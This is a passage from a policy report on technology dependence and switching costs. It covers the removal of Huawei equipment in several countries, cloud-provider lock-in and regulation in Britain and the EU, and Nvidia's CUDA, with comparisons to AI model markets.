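The state also gave Huawei financial support. *Backfire*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, puts the total at $75 billion by 2019, including $46.3 billion in credit and $25 billion in tax breaks (Balbontin, 2025). Ren has conceded that without protection from foreign competitors "Huawei would no longer exist".

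Subsidies explain how Huawei could offer low prices, but customers still had to replace equipment they already owned. Huawei's best opportunity came when operators moved to a new generation of technology and had to buy new radios anyway. In 2009 Norway's largest operator, Telenor, chose Huawei to rebuild a radio network that European companies had supplied. Ten years later it chose Ericsson for 5G and planned to phase Huawei out over four to five years. Denmark's TDC switched from Ericsson to Huawei in 2013 and began switching back in 2019. Neither government had ordered a removal, although security concerns about Huawei were already being discussed.

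By 2016 Huawei had about 30 per cent of the world's radio equipment market, according to Balbontin. Its position does not depend only on sales in China. Rhodium Group calculates that Huawei and ZTE have made roughly half of all 5G radio sales outside China and the G7 bloc since 2018. CSIS's *An “America First” Tech Stack Cannot Be America Alone* cites industry sources who rank Huawei first worldwide even when China is excluded.

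### The American removal

The United States had the easiest task because its largest carriers had kept Huawei out of their networks under government pressure. Most of the Huawei equipment belonged to small rural carriers, and in 2020 Congress required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to pay them to remove, replace and destroy it.

The early estimates were far too low. Carriers told the FCC in 2020 that the work would cost about $1.8 billion, and Congress provided $1.9 billion that December. After carriers filed detailed applications, the FCC approved costs of $4.98 billion. The total rose partly because Congress had raised the size limit for eligible carriers from two million customers to ten million. The $1.9 billion covered less than two-fifths of the approved costs, and small carriers could not make up the rest. SI Wireless, which serves Tennessee and Kentucky, used its official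 progress reports to complain about the shortfall, according to Telecompetitor's *SI Wireless Again Scolds FCC for Lack of Rip-and-Replace Reimbursement*.

In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The FCC then fully funded the carriers with up to two million customers and gave most of them until 8 May 2026 to finish the work. By mid-June 2026 they had finished it for 53 of 126 applications, or 42 per cent, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Most of the others received extensions. Level 3, a larger carrier, got only about 30 per cent of its approved costs and has until May 2027.

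Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) reports that only 13 projects had been finished by December 2025. The jump from 13 to 53 in the year after full funding arrived suggests that lack of money had caused much of the delay, but carriers also had other problems. In the latest round of progress reports to the FCC, 35 per cent described trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the earlier proportion. About 15 per cent were short of workers, and 11 per cent were waiting for permits or site access.

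Taxpayers may end up paying little of the second instalment. The FCC repaid the $3.08 billion loan with proceeds from a June 2026 auction of radio frequencies, which raised $3.57 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

### Britain's seven years

Britain depended on Huawei much more heavily. BT had bought its equipment since 2005, and Huawei's radios carried a large part of the country's 4G traffic. In January 2020 the government decided to keep Huawei out of the 5G core and limit it to 35 per cent of the radio network. In July it banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

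Ministers estimated that the January and July decisions together would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. £2 billion is about £25 for each of some 80 million mobile subscriptions. In January, when BT faced only the cap, it estimated its own cost at £500 million. In July, it said the same sum could cover full removal.

BT could do this because it had time. Executives from BT and Vodafone had told a parliamentary committee that they needed at least five years, and preferably seven, and that a rushed removal would cut off customers' service while crews worked. The government gave them seven years. It later extended the deadline for the core from January to December 2023, but it has kept the 2027 deadline for the radios.

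### Germany and the European Union

Germany has asked for less. Under a July 2024 agreement, its operators must remove Huawei and ZTE components from the 5G core by the end of 2026 and replace the Chinese software that manages their radio and transport networks by the end of 2029. They may keep the radios. In a 2020 internal paper reported by the newspaper *Handelsblatt*, Deutsche Telekom expected a complete removal to cost at least €3 billion and take five years.

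The EU began by recommending 5G security measures to member states in January 2020, without imposing a ban (Fortune, 2020). By June 2023, only ten of the 27 had used them to restrict or exclude risky suppliers.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a binding law to revise the Cybersecurity Act. Under the draft, the Commission could designate a country as a source of risk and then restrict components from any supplier based in that country or owned or controlled by it. Mobile operators would have three years to remove a designated supplier's components from key parts of their 5G networks, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026).

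Member states have since softened the draft. In September they asked for a deadline that could vary with the security risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. In late November Politico reported that they had dropped the power to designate countries. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) explains that regulators could still ban or remove equipment from individual companies. Huawei therefore remains at risk. The law is not yet final, and no EU-wide removal deadline has taken effect.

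The cost is disputed. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) puts the cost to mobile operators at €3.4–4.3 billion a year over three years, or €10–13 billion in all. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the operators' trade association, estimates €30–40 billion in *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks*. Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026) reported that in September the chief executives of 17 European operators cited the €40 billion figure.

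In *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear*, Huang (2026) describes the operators' cost estimate as roughly three times the Commission's, but the two cover different networks. Telecompaper's *EU operators estimate cost of replacing risky network vendors* breaks the operators' figure down into €16–22 billion for mobile networks, up to €5 billion for fixed networks and €9–12 billion for transport. For mobile networks alone, the operators' estimate is about 1.6 times the Commission's, although some transport equipment also serves mobile users.

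The operators' figure may be too high or too low. Seven operators commissioned the study, and Iain Morris, an editor at the trade publication Light Reading, argues that Huawei is a major source of the trade association's income, partly as one of the largest exhibitors at its annual congress. Digi.no's *Huawei for dyrt å erstatte i Europa* reports that Huawei denies any part in the study, and that Morris also says a poor source can still be right. The figure could be too low because it leaves out some real costs, such as writing off equipment before the end of its life. The Next Web's *Chinese chamber of commerce puts a $432bn price tag* reports that China's chamber of commerce in the EU commissioned a broader estimate of €367.8 billion, which covers 18 sectors of the economy.

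A more basic problem is that a replacement bill includes more than the cost of switching. Operators replace their equipment regularly and would have paid for much of the new equipment anyway. Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy that has long criticised Huawei, makes this point about Europe's Chinese equipment, much of which is already in the middle or at the end of its life.

A simple model shows how much the notice period matters. Suppose equipment lasts ten years and loses value evenly, and that a network contains equal amounts of every age. If a government gives *n* years' notice, and operators use each piece until it wears out or the deadline arrives, the share of the equipment's original value that they lose is

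(10 − *n*)² / 200.

In this model, operators lose 50 per cent of the replacement cost if they get no notice, 24.5 per cent with three years' notice and 4.5 per cent with seven. For equipment that costs €35 billion to replace, the loss is about €8.6 billion at three years and €1.6 billion at seven. The true cost is higher, because the model leaves out testing, integration and the higher prices that Ericsson and Nokia might charge with a competitor gone. But it explains why BT's estimate barely moved and why European governments are arguing about the deadline.

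Michael Kratsios's remark that countries found Huawei too cumbersome to replace is therefore partly right. Replacing it takes years, but a rich country can afford to do it. Even the operators' estimate for mobile networks comes to €30–42 per connection, according to ICT Business, or about a euro a month over three years.

### Countries that kept Huawei

Many countries do not want to replace their Huawei equipment. Balbontin estimates that, as of September 2025, about 3.2 billion people outside China lived in countries whose 5G networks used it. These countries included nine American allies, among them Spain, Italy, the Netherlands, South Korea and Turkey. Six more allies, including Britain, Germany and France, were phasing the equipment out.

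Price is the most common reason countries choose Huawei. *America Lost the 5G Race* (Krejsa, Costello and Benich, 2026), a commentary from Carnegie Mellon University, argues that American warnings won sympathy from developing countries but could not make up for the extra cost of Western equipment. It adds that the bans came too late, because it is hard to persuade anyone to stop using equipment that already works. Washington also had no large American maker of mobile radios to offer, so it was in effect promoting Swedish, Finnish and South Korean companies.

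Huawei and ZTE can also supply nearly all the equipment for a network at once. Rhodium Group reports that in 2024 they had a third of the market for operators' routers and 40 per cent of the market for optical transport equipment. A government with few engineers can order a complete network along with a loan to pay for it.

Other countries judged the risk differently or thought they could contain it. KPN, the largest Dutch operator, chose Huawei's radios in 2019 but wanted a Western supplier for its new core network. Hungary's government under Viktor Orbán courted Chinese investment and saw no reason to offend Beijing. India, by contrast, left Huawei out of its 5G trials in 2021, a year after Chinese and Indian soldiers fought a deadly battle on their border. It did so even though it is not an American treaty ally and its operators are very sensitive to price.

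India's operators had used Chinese equipment for years. If dependence on that equipment gave China strong political power over India, we would expect India to have hesitated to move away from it.

### Who gained leverage

No government has published evidence that China has used, or threatened to use, Huawei equipment to shut down another country's network. Fear that it could do so is still reasonable, because a supplier that writes a network's software updates could in principle disable the network or stop fixing its faults, and a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work. China may also be saving such a move for a war.

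The evidence on spying is more substantial, though much of it is contested. In 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters, which China had built and equipped, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China and Huawei, one of the suppliers, denied it. British inspectors who spent years examining Huawei's code found serious flaws, but blamed these on bad engineering rather than the Chinese state.

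China has also shown that it can spy without Huawei, so removing a supplier closes only one route into a network. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers, whom researchers named Salt Typhoon, had broken into AT&T, Verizon and other carriers. The largest of these carriers had little or no Huawei equipment.

China's documented pressure has come through trade. In December 2019 its ambassador in Berlin warned of consequences if Germany excluded Huawei, and mentioned how many German cars China buys. Sweden banned Huawei from its 5G networks in October 2020. In July 2021 the state-owned operator China Mobile gave Ericsson about 2 per cent of a large 5G contract, down from 11 per cent in the previous round. Sweden kept the ban despite Ericsson's lost business and its earlier lobbying against the ban.

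The EU's partial retreat in November 2026 is a better example of successful pressure. Beijing had warned in January that it would take "necessary measures" to protect its companies, according to MLex's *China pushes back on EU plan to phase out 'high-risk' ICT suppliers* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), citing Politico, attributes the governments' change of mind to fear of commercial reprisals.

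Beijing threatened European exports to China, which it could have done even if Europe had never bought Huawei equipment, so the influence it won did not come from the installed base. Europe's dependence on the equipment made removal expensive and gave operators a reason to lobby against it. That helped Huawei's sales, but it is a weaker form of leverage than the power to switch off a network.

### American controls on Huawei's chips

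The United States did have a chokepoint, because Huawei depended on American technology. In 2019 American companies made up 33 of Huawei's 92 main suppliers and received about a third of its spending. That May the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars companies from selling it American technology without a licence. In May and August 2020 the department extended the controls to chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software. This cut Huawei off from the most advanced chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer.

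Balbontin argues that the controls backfired. Huawei's share of the global telecom equipment market rose from 29 per cent in early 2018 to 31 per cent in 2024, while American companies lost at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. His summary puts the 2024 share at 34 per cent, but also describes it as two points higher than in 2018.

Huawei's other businesses had a very different experience:

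| Huawei's share of world sales | Before | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom equipment | 29% (early 2018) | 31% (2024) |
| Smartphones | 20% (2019) | near zero, then 4% (December 2024) |
| Smartphone chips | 16% (second quarter of 2020) | zero (second quarter of 2022), then 4% (early 2025) |

A phone needs the most efficient chips available, and outside China it also needs Google's apps, which Huawei lost under the controls. A base station runs on mains power, so it can use older and larger chips. Huawei had also been preparing for such controls since 2012 by building stockpiles, designing its own chips and spending heavily on research.

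A stable world share can also hide losses abroad. China supplied 59 per cent of Huawei's revenue in 2019 and 71 per cent in 2024. Suppose, for illustration, that China makes up 30 per cent of the equipment market, and Huawei has half of the sales there and a fifth of the sales elsewhere. Its world share is then 29 per cent. If its share rises to 65 per cent in China and falls to 16.5 per cent elsewhere, its world share rises to 31 per cent, even though it has lost about a sixth of its foreign share. China's 5G quotas pushed Huawei's sales in this direction.

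ITIF's figures are good evidence that the controls did not cripple Huawei's network business, but weaker evidence that they helped it, since nobody knows how large Huawei would have become with unlimited access to TSMC.

The controls did change one important decision, Britain's, by making Huawei a less reliable supplier. In January 2020 Britain had let Huawei stay despite intense American lobbying. After Washington extended the controls in May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, and that the Centre could no longer vouch for their security. Britain announced its ban in July.

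### How far the comparison with AI holds

Huawei's radios tie an operator to Huawei's software and updates, whereas AI chips can run any developer's models. Selling the hardware first therefore creates much less dependence in AI than it did in telecoms.

An operator that chooses the wrong radio is also stuck with it for about ten years, while a company that chooses an AI model will see better ones within months. A network has to work as a whole, so one incompatible supplier can degrade service for everybody in a region, but a ministry can use one model for translation and another for coding without either affecting the other. Switching models also doesn't require heavy equipment, such as the cranes used to replace radios.

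A closed model that runs on its developer's servers is most like a Huawei network, because in both cases the supplier keeps control after the sale. An open-weight model is the least similar.

Krejsa and colleagues accept that AI differs from 5G, with more varied inputs and a market driven more by consumers. But they argue that the parallel holds where it matters, because most of the world is sensitive to price, and in 5G "good enough, cheap enough" beat better products that cost more. They see Qwen and DeepSeek in Huawei's old position, since their models are close behind the leaders and free to download.

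This reply is strong because it does not depend on bundling or lock-in, but it is also an argument against the first-mover claim. Huawei arrived after Western companies had built the industry and signed up most of the world's operators, and it won on price. If AI follows the same pattern as 5G, today's leaders are in the position of Nortel and Ericsson, and deploying early will not protect them. Krejsa and colleagues therefore recommend affordable open models and support for developers in other countries, such as France's Mistral.

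Low prices help explain why customers choose a supplier, but they are a weaker explanation of why customers stay. Huawei's customers stayed partly because its radios were already installed on their masts, whereas a bank that chose Qwen for its price can leave when another model is cheaper. Free model weights are also a smaller saving than a cheap radio, because the user still has to pay for the chips and electricity to run them.

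Replacing AI models could become more like replacing telecom equipment as AI moves into machines. Rhodium Group expects 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, to connect robots, vehicles and sensors in factories and ports, and expects China to sell the network and the machines together. It thinks countries such as Brazil may accept the risk of relying on one supplier because the package is cheap and complete. If a port bought its radios, its automated cranes and the models that steer them from one company, removing them would be a task like BT's removal of Huawei equipment, for which BT needed a seven-year deadline.

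## Cloud platforms and the cost of leaving them

A cloud provider rents out computing power and storage in its own data centres. A customer can change provider by moving only data and software, without the cranes and site permits that a mobile operator needs to replace its radios, yet few do. Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened the market in 2006 and Microsoft's Azure followed in 2010, so there are about twenty years of evidence on how well software alone can keep customers from leaving.

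### What holds a customer in place

Cloud providers usually let customers bring data in free but charge them to take it out. These egress fees start at about nine US cents a gigabyte on AWS's public price list and fall with volume, so moving 100 terabytes costs around $7,800. In *Appendix M*, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority calculated what real customers would pay to move all their stored data once. On average, the fees would be at most 5 per cent of annual cloud spending if spread over a three-year contract, or up to 10 per cent if paid in a single year.

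AWS and Microsoft objected that the calculation used list prices, although many customers negotiate discounts. Oracle, a smaller rival, thought the percentages understated the problem, because a $10 million fee can frighten a customer even when it is a tiny part of the bill. But most customers don't regard the fees as the main obstacle. According to the CMA's *Appendix O*, one said that the fees had never exceeded 0.5 per cent of its monthly bill, and that the main burden of switching was time and effort. Egress fees matter more to a customer that wants to use two clouds permanently, because it pays every time data moves between them. One customer put that cost at ten times the fee for leaving.

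Much of the time and effort of leaving a cloud platform goes into replacing services that have no exact equivalent elsewhere. Rented servers and plain storage are similar on every large cloud, but providers also sell specialised services that save a customer's staff work every day, such as databases that the provider maintains. To move a program from Amazon's DynamoDB database to a Google database, engineers must convert the records, rewrite the parts of the program that use them, and test the result.

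A company that switches must also retrain its engineers or hire new ones, and meanwhile the experienced engineers are slower and make more mistakes.

Discounts for committed spending can discourage a customer from moving even the work that would be easy to move. Suppose a company buys £10 million of cloud services a year, of which £7 million can't realistically move. Its provider offers 10 per cent off everything if the company commits to the full £10 million, cutting the bill to £9 million. If the company moves the other £3 million of work to a rival, it loses the discount on the £7 million that stays. The rival must then do the £3 million of work for £2 million, a discount of 33 per cent, to match the offer.

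Software licences can favour one cloud too. Many companies run Microsoft's Windows Server and SQL Server database, and Microsoft also sells a cloud to run them on. It can charge AWS and Google more for the software than it charges some of its own cloud customers. In most cases it also stops customers from using licences they already own on those two rivals' clouds.

Finally, a customer usually has to run the old and new systems side by side until it trusts the new one. If it pays £6 million a year for each system and runs both for six months, it spends an extra £3 million before it saves anything. One customer quoted in the CMA's *Cloud infrastructure services provisional decision report* (2025) expected a switch to take 12 months and occupy about 1,000 employees. If each employee spent a quarter of the year on the switch and cost £60,000 a year, the labour alone would cost £15 million.

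### A company that left

The American software company 37signals, which makes the project-management tool Basecamp, published unusually detailed figures on its move from AWS to its own servers. It spent about $3.2 million on cloud services in 2022. It announced in October 2022 that it would leave, bought about $700,000 of servers, and had moved its main applications by June 2023. Its cloud bill fell by $1.9 million, to about $1.3 million a year.

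At that rate, the savings covered the price of the servers in under five months. This leaves out the engineers' time, which the company did not report as a separate cost. If ten engineers, at $200,000 a year each, spent half their time on the move for six months, that would add $500,000, and the savings would cover the whole move in about eight months.

The remaining bill was mostly for stored files, which 37signals left on AWS until a long contract expired in 2025. Replacement storage cost about $1.5 million to buy and less than $200,000 a year to run, and would pay for itself in about 16 months. AWS waived egress fees of about $250,000. Paying them would have delayed breaking even by about three months, which would not have changed the company's decision. The contract delayed this part of the move by much more than three months.

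37signals was well placed to leave because it had run its own servers before, its use of computing power was steady, and it relied on few of Amazon's specialised services. A bank with hundreds of older applications would face a much larger job. The company also would have had no reason to publicise a failure, so its figures show only that leaving can be cheap.

### What the British investigation found

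Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, asked the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to investigate the cloud market in October 2023. The CMA collected spending records from AWS, Microsoft and Google, asked large customers for evidence, and commissioned interviews with other customers. It concluded in July 2025 that competition was not working well.

British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation summary of final decision* (2025). AWS and Microsoft each had 30–40 per cent of the market for basic infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area, and Google had 5–10 per cent. AWS and Microsoft had both earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. The CMA calculated that if weak competition raised prices by 5 per cent, British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year.

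Less than 1 per cent of customers switched provider each year. To measure this, the regulator matched customers' names across the three providers' records. It counted a customer as switching if its spending with one provider fell by more than 85 per cent in a year and at least 60 per cent of the lost spending reappeared at another. Most of those that switched spent only about $1,000 to $5,000 a year.

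This method misses a company that moves half its work, or one that returns to its own servers as 37signals did. AWS and Microsoft submitted a survey that asked companies whether they had ever switched providers. The CMA gave it little weight, because a company could answer yes after moving only a handful of applications.

More customers use several clouds than switch between them. In 2023, 7.5 per cent of customers bought from at least two of the three largest providers, according to the CMA's *Appendix I*. These were mostly large organisations and accounted for 41 per cent of spending. But a customer with two clouds typically spent about 80 per cent of its cloud budget on one of them, so the second was rarely a full substitute.

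Customers may rarely switch clouds because they have little to gain, so low switching rates do not prove lock-in. Some customers told the CMA that the three large clouds were broadly equivalent and quickly copied one another's innovations. When the clouds are this similar, the yearly gain *g* from switching is small, so even a modest switching cost *C* is enough to keep customers under the rule that a user leaves when *g* × *T* > *C*. The CMA still had good reason to worry, because providers that expect few customers to leave have less incentive to offer them a better deal.

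The regulator cleared committed-spend discounts but found that the other three barriers harmed competition:

| Barrier | Finding in July 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Egress fees | Harm competition, especially for small customers and those with a lot of data | Free when a customer leaves; charged at cost when it uses two clouds |
| Technical differences | Harm competition | Some direct links between rival clouds; the CMA wants more |
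| Committed-spend discounts | No harm in their current form, since rivals can compete profitably | No action |
| Microsoft's software licences | Harm competition from AWS and Google | The CMA has proposed new powers over Microsoft |

Microsoft replied that the cloud market had "never been so dynamic and competitive", and AWS called the proposed action "unwarranted", according to *U.K. Watchdog Doubles Down on AWS, Microsoft Competition Concerns*.

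Microsoft has a point that the market is dynamic. AWS had a four-year head start, and hardly any customers switched, yet its share of the infrastructure market has fallen since 2020 while Microsoft's has grown. This was possible because British cloud spending rose by nearly 30 per cent a year. Almost two-thirds of the spending in 2024 was new since 2020, and providers could compete for much of it without persuading anyone to move existing systems. Microsoft also already supplied most companies with their office software, and its licences made its own cloud cheaper for many of them. Microsoft's early lead in business software seems to have helped it gain cloud share despite AWS's head start.

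### New rules for switching

The investigators recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board accepted voluntary changes instead. The two companies agreed to charge no egress fees for at least 180 days when a British customer leaves, even if it moves only one service, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). They also agreed to link their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

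Kip Meek, who had chaired the investigation, called this "perfectly sensible and pragmatic" in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*, while an executive at the British cloud company Civo warned that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce. But the companies agreed to write their fee promises into customers' contracts, so customers can enforce those even if the regulator cannot.

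In October the CMA judged that AWS and Microsoft had made progress but needed to do more, for example to simplify how customers manage logins across clouds. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the CMA will review progress again in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full cloud investigation. The CMA also proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software because the company had made no material progress on licences. It must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

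The European Union chose binding rules. Its Data Act took effect in three stages, which Kennedys' *From hitch to switch* sets out:

- On 11 January 2024 the act entered into force, and providers could charge customers no more for switching than it cost them.
- On 12 September 2025 most of its switching rights began to apply. A customer can leave with at most two months' notice, and the provider must normally complete the transfer within 30 days. If that is technically impossible, the provider can take up to seven months.
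- From 12 January 2027 providers may not charge for switching at all.

*The digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that providers may still impose a proportionate penalty on a customer that breaks a fixed-term contract, and may charge the cost of moving data between two clouds that a customer uses in parallel. The act is weakest on specialised services. In *Data Act cloud switching provisions*, the law firm Taylor Wessing says it thinks that, for anything beyond basic infrastructure, the old provider need not ensure that exported data works at the new one. A customer could therefore get its database records free of charge and still spend a year rewriting the software that uses them.

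The act has already changed prices. In September 2025, Microsoft capped its charges for moving data between clouds at cost, in both Britain and the EU. IBM planned to charge departing customers at cost in the EU but not in Britain, according to the CMA's *Appendix N*, which suggests that the law made the difference. Nobody has yet shown that more customers are switching as a result. EU governments are negotiating amendments to the act as part of a wider revision of digital law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*.

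### Public bodies that tried to leave

Governments have tried to leave American suppliers both for political reasons and to save money. Most of the best-documented cases involve office software and email, which governments increasingly buy as cloud services.

Munich's city council decided in 2003 to replace Windows with the free operating system Linux. Moving some 15,000 computers took about ten years, and the city estimated that it had saved more than €10 million. But staff complained about faults and had trouble exchanging documents with other authorities, which still used Microsoft's formats. In 2017 the council voted to return to Windows, at a cost of about €50 million. The return was partly due to a network effect, since Munich could not change what the other authorities used.

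The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has moved faster. In 2025 it took about six months to transfer more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source email software. By December it had replaced Microsoft Office on nearly 80 per cent of its computers outside the tax administration. It expected to save more than €15 million a year in licence fees and to spend €9 million in 2026 on completing the move, so the savings would cover that spending in about seven months. These figures exclude lost working time. Judges and police officers complained of email failures and delays, and the state's digital minister acknowledged mistakes. The remaining computers are the hardest to convert because they run specialised programs that depend on Word or Excel.

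France has been slow to move its Health Data Hub, a national store of medical records for researchers, off Microsoft's Azure cloud. It placed the hub there in 2019, and the health minister promised in 2020 to move it within two years, but it was still there in 2025. Officials had argued that no European provider met all the hub's technical requirements. As they waited, they built more of the system around Microsoft's services.

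These cases suggest that a determined government can leave its provider, but that doing so takes years and causes some disruption. Leaving can therefore work as a response to a price rise, but it is too slow to help with a sudden loss of service.

### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions barred American companies from providing Khan with services. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

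Microsoft disputes part of this account. It acknowledged that it was in contact with the court during the process that led to Khan's "disconnection" from its services, but denied ever stopping or suspending service to the court as a whole. Its statement did not make clear whether Microsoft or the court had disconnected him. In both versions, an official of an international court lost an American company's service because of an American sanctions order.

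The sanctions had not coerced the court by July, when its judges refused to withdraw the warrant. The dispute also lost Microsoft a customer. In October the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package developed for the German government.

In a less ambiguous case, in July 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, and Microsoft cut off its email and other services within days. Indian law had not required this. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after the cutoff. A government can therefore gain leverage over a cloud provider's foreign customers even if the provider is based elsewhere, as long as the provider does enough business in that government's territory to fear its penalties. Customers can also challenge a cutoff in their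 own courts.

Surveillance is a separate risk. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, courts can order American companies to hand over data they control even if it is stored abroad, so keeping data in an American-owned data centre in another country does not exempt it from such orders. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent.

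To reassure European customers, Microsoft promised in April 2025 to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. A challenge could delay a suspension, but the company would have to obey the order if it lost.

### Europe's response

The European Commission presented its European Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June 2026. Later that month, foreign users lost access to the American model Fable 5, which added to the concern behind the package. The package includes the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. When the Commission announced plans for the act in 2025, it aimed to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to strengthen European cloud providers. The European Parliament and the member states must still approve the act before it becomes law.

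Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated in 2025 that European providers had about 15 per cent of the European cloud market, down from 29 per cent in 2017, while AWS, Microsoft and Google together had about 70 per cent. European providers kept growing, but the market grew much faster.

Critics object that only about a tenth of cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty requirement under the proposed act. The criticism is persuasive if the act is meant to build up European rivals. If the requirement applies only to public bodies, which account for a fifth of cloud spending, and the affected contracts are of average size, it would direct only 2 per cent of the market to providers that meet the strongest standard.

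Applying the requirement to a tenth of government systems could be enough to limit the damage from a cutoff, provided that tenth includes the essential ones. A government could manage for a few weeks without its tourism website, but not without the systems that pay pensions or dispatch ambulances. Extending the requirement to every system would force many agencies to pay more for less capable services, with little gain in security. The government would still need to check what the essential systems depend on, because a hospital database on a French cloud is of little use in a cutoff if staff log in through Microsoft.

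### Does the lock-in carry over to AI models?

Many companies use AI models through the cloud platform that already holds their data, and the large platforms sell models from several developers. Anthropic's Claude is available on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, and AWS also offers Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. An AWS customer can replace Claude with Qwen without moving its data, paying egress fees or signing a new cloud contract. It only has to adjust its prompts and test the new model.

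Lock-in to a cloud can therefore make it easier to switch between models. It also protects the cloud provider rather than the model developer. A German manufacturer that can't easily leave AWS will probably remain Amazon's customer for years, but that does not guarantee Anthropic any of its business.

The American government could still order AWS to stop serving a foreign customer, who would then lose access to Qwen there along with the American models. The customer could download Qwen again but would need somewhere else to run it.

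A cloud provider could also use its position to favour its own AI products, as Microsoft has done with software licences. An assistant built into the email and documents that employees already use has an advantage even over a better one they must open separately. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, plans to check whether Microsoft's customers can freely choose AI tools other than its Copilot assistant, according to Stanciuc. Microsoft says that Copilot and its other products are open and work with rivals' software. In its 2025 decision, the CMA found that AI had so far played only a limited role in how customers chose a cloud provider, but expected it to become more important.

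AI may also make clouds easier to leave. Much of the cost of switching comes from rewriting and testing software, which AI models increasingly do. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce this effort "at least to a degree", and AWS and Microsoft already offer AI tools that help with migration. Suppose rewriting and testing make up 60 per cent of the cost of a £10 million migration, and AI halves that cost. The total falls to £7 million, and a move that saves £2.5 million a year pays for itself in under three years instead of four. Customers will still have to retrain staff, run two systems for a time and wait for contracts to end.

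## American AI chips and the AI export programme

The American lead in AI is much larger in chips than in models. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design nearly all the AI chips now used in data centres. Rhodium Group rated the United States and its partners as dominant in chips and cloud services, but only level with China in models. Nvidia also has a long head start and its own software, which does not run on rivals' chips. If an early lead creates lasting dependence anywhere in AI, it should do so in chips.

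### How CUDA ties developers to Nvidia

Nvidia first made graphics processors for video games. These chips suit AI because they carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that lets programmers use the chips for work other than graphics. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades adding libraries of ready-made code to CUDA.

Most AI researchers never write CUDA code. They write in a free framework called PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's libraries. Another manufacturer can supply its own libraries so that the same PyTorch program can run on its chips, but the program may run slowly or fail. Engineers then have to rewrite the kernels, the short pieces of code that carry out single operations, to suit the new chip's memory and layout. They also have to change how the chips exchange results, because a large model occupies many chips and each manufacturer links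 them differently. After that they test everything again, since chips round numbers slightly differently and small errors can build up over weeks of training.

Serving a model, which means running it to answer users' requests, is easier to move to a new type of chip than training is. Serving repeats the same operations on a small group of chips, and if one chip fails, another group can take the request. Training keeps thousands of chips synchronized for weeks, and a single fault can stop them all.

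Unlike most AI models, CUDA has a strong network effect. Because so many people use it, outside programmers write their tools for it first, universities teach it, and engineers can usually find someone who has already solved their problem.

Whether it is worth leaving Nvidia depends heavily on the size of the user. Suppose a rival's chips do the same work for 30 per cent less. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on Nvidia chips would save $300 million a year. If the move takes 250 engineers a year, at $400,000 each, it would cost $100 million, which the laboratory would recover in four months. A company that spends $1 million a year would save only $300,000 a year. If its move takes five engineers a year, it would need almost seven years to recover the $2 million cost, by which time the chips would be obsolete. Small users should therefore be much more locked in to CUDA than the large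 laboratories that train the leading models.

### Selling chips to keep China dependent

In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said he wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The reasoning is that a Chinese company with Nvidia chips will write more code for CUDA. Each sale also takes a customer away from Huawei, which needs money and bug reports to improve its own chips. *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, published by Just Security, argues that a chip is like a generator, because the manufacturer can't control what it powers after the sale and the owner can replace it later.

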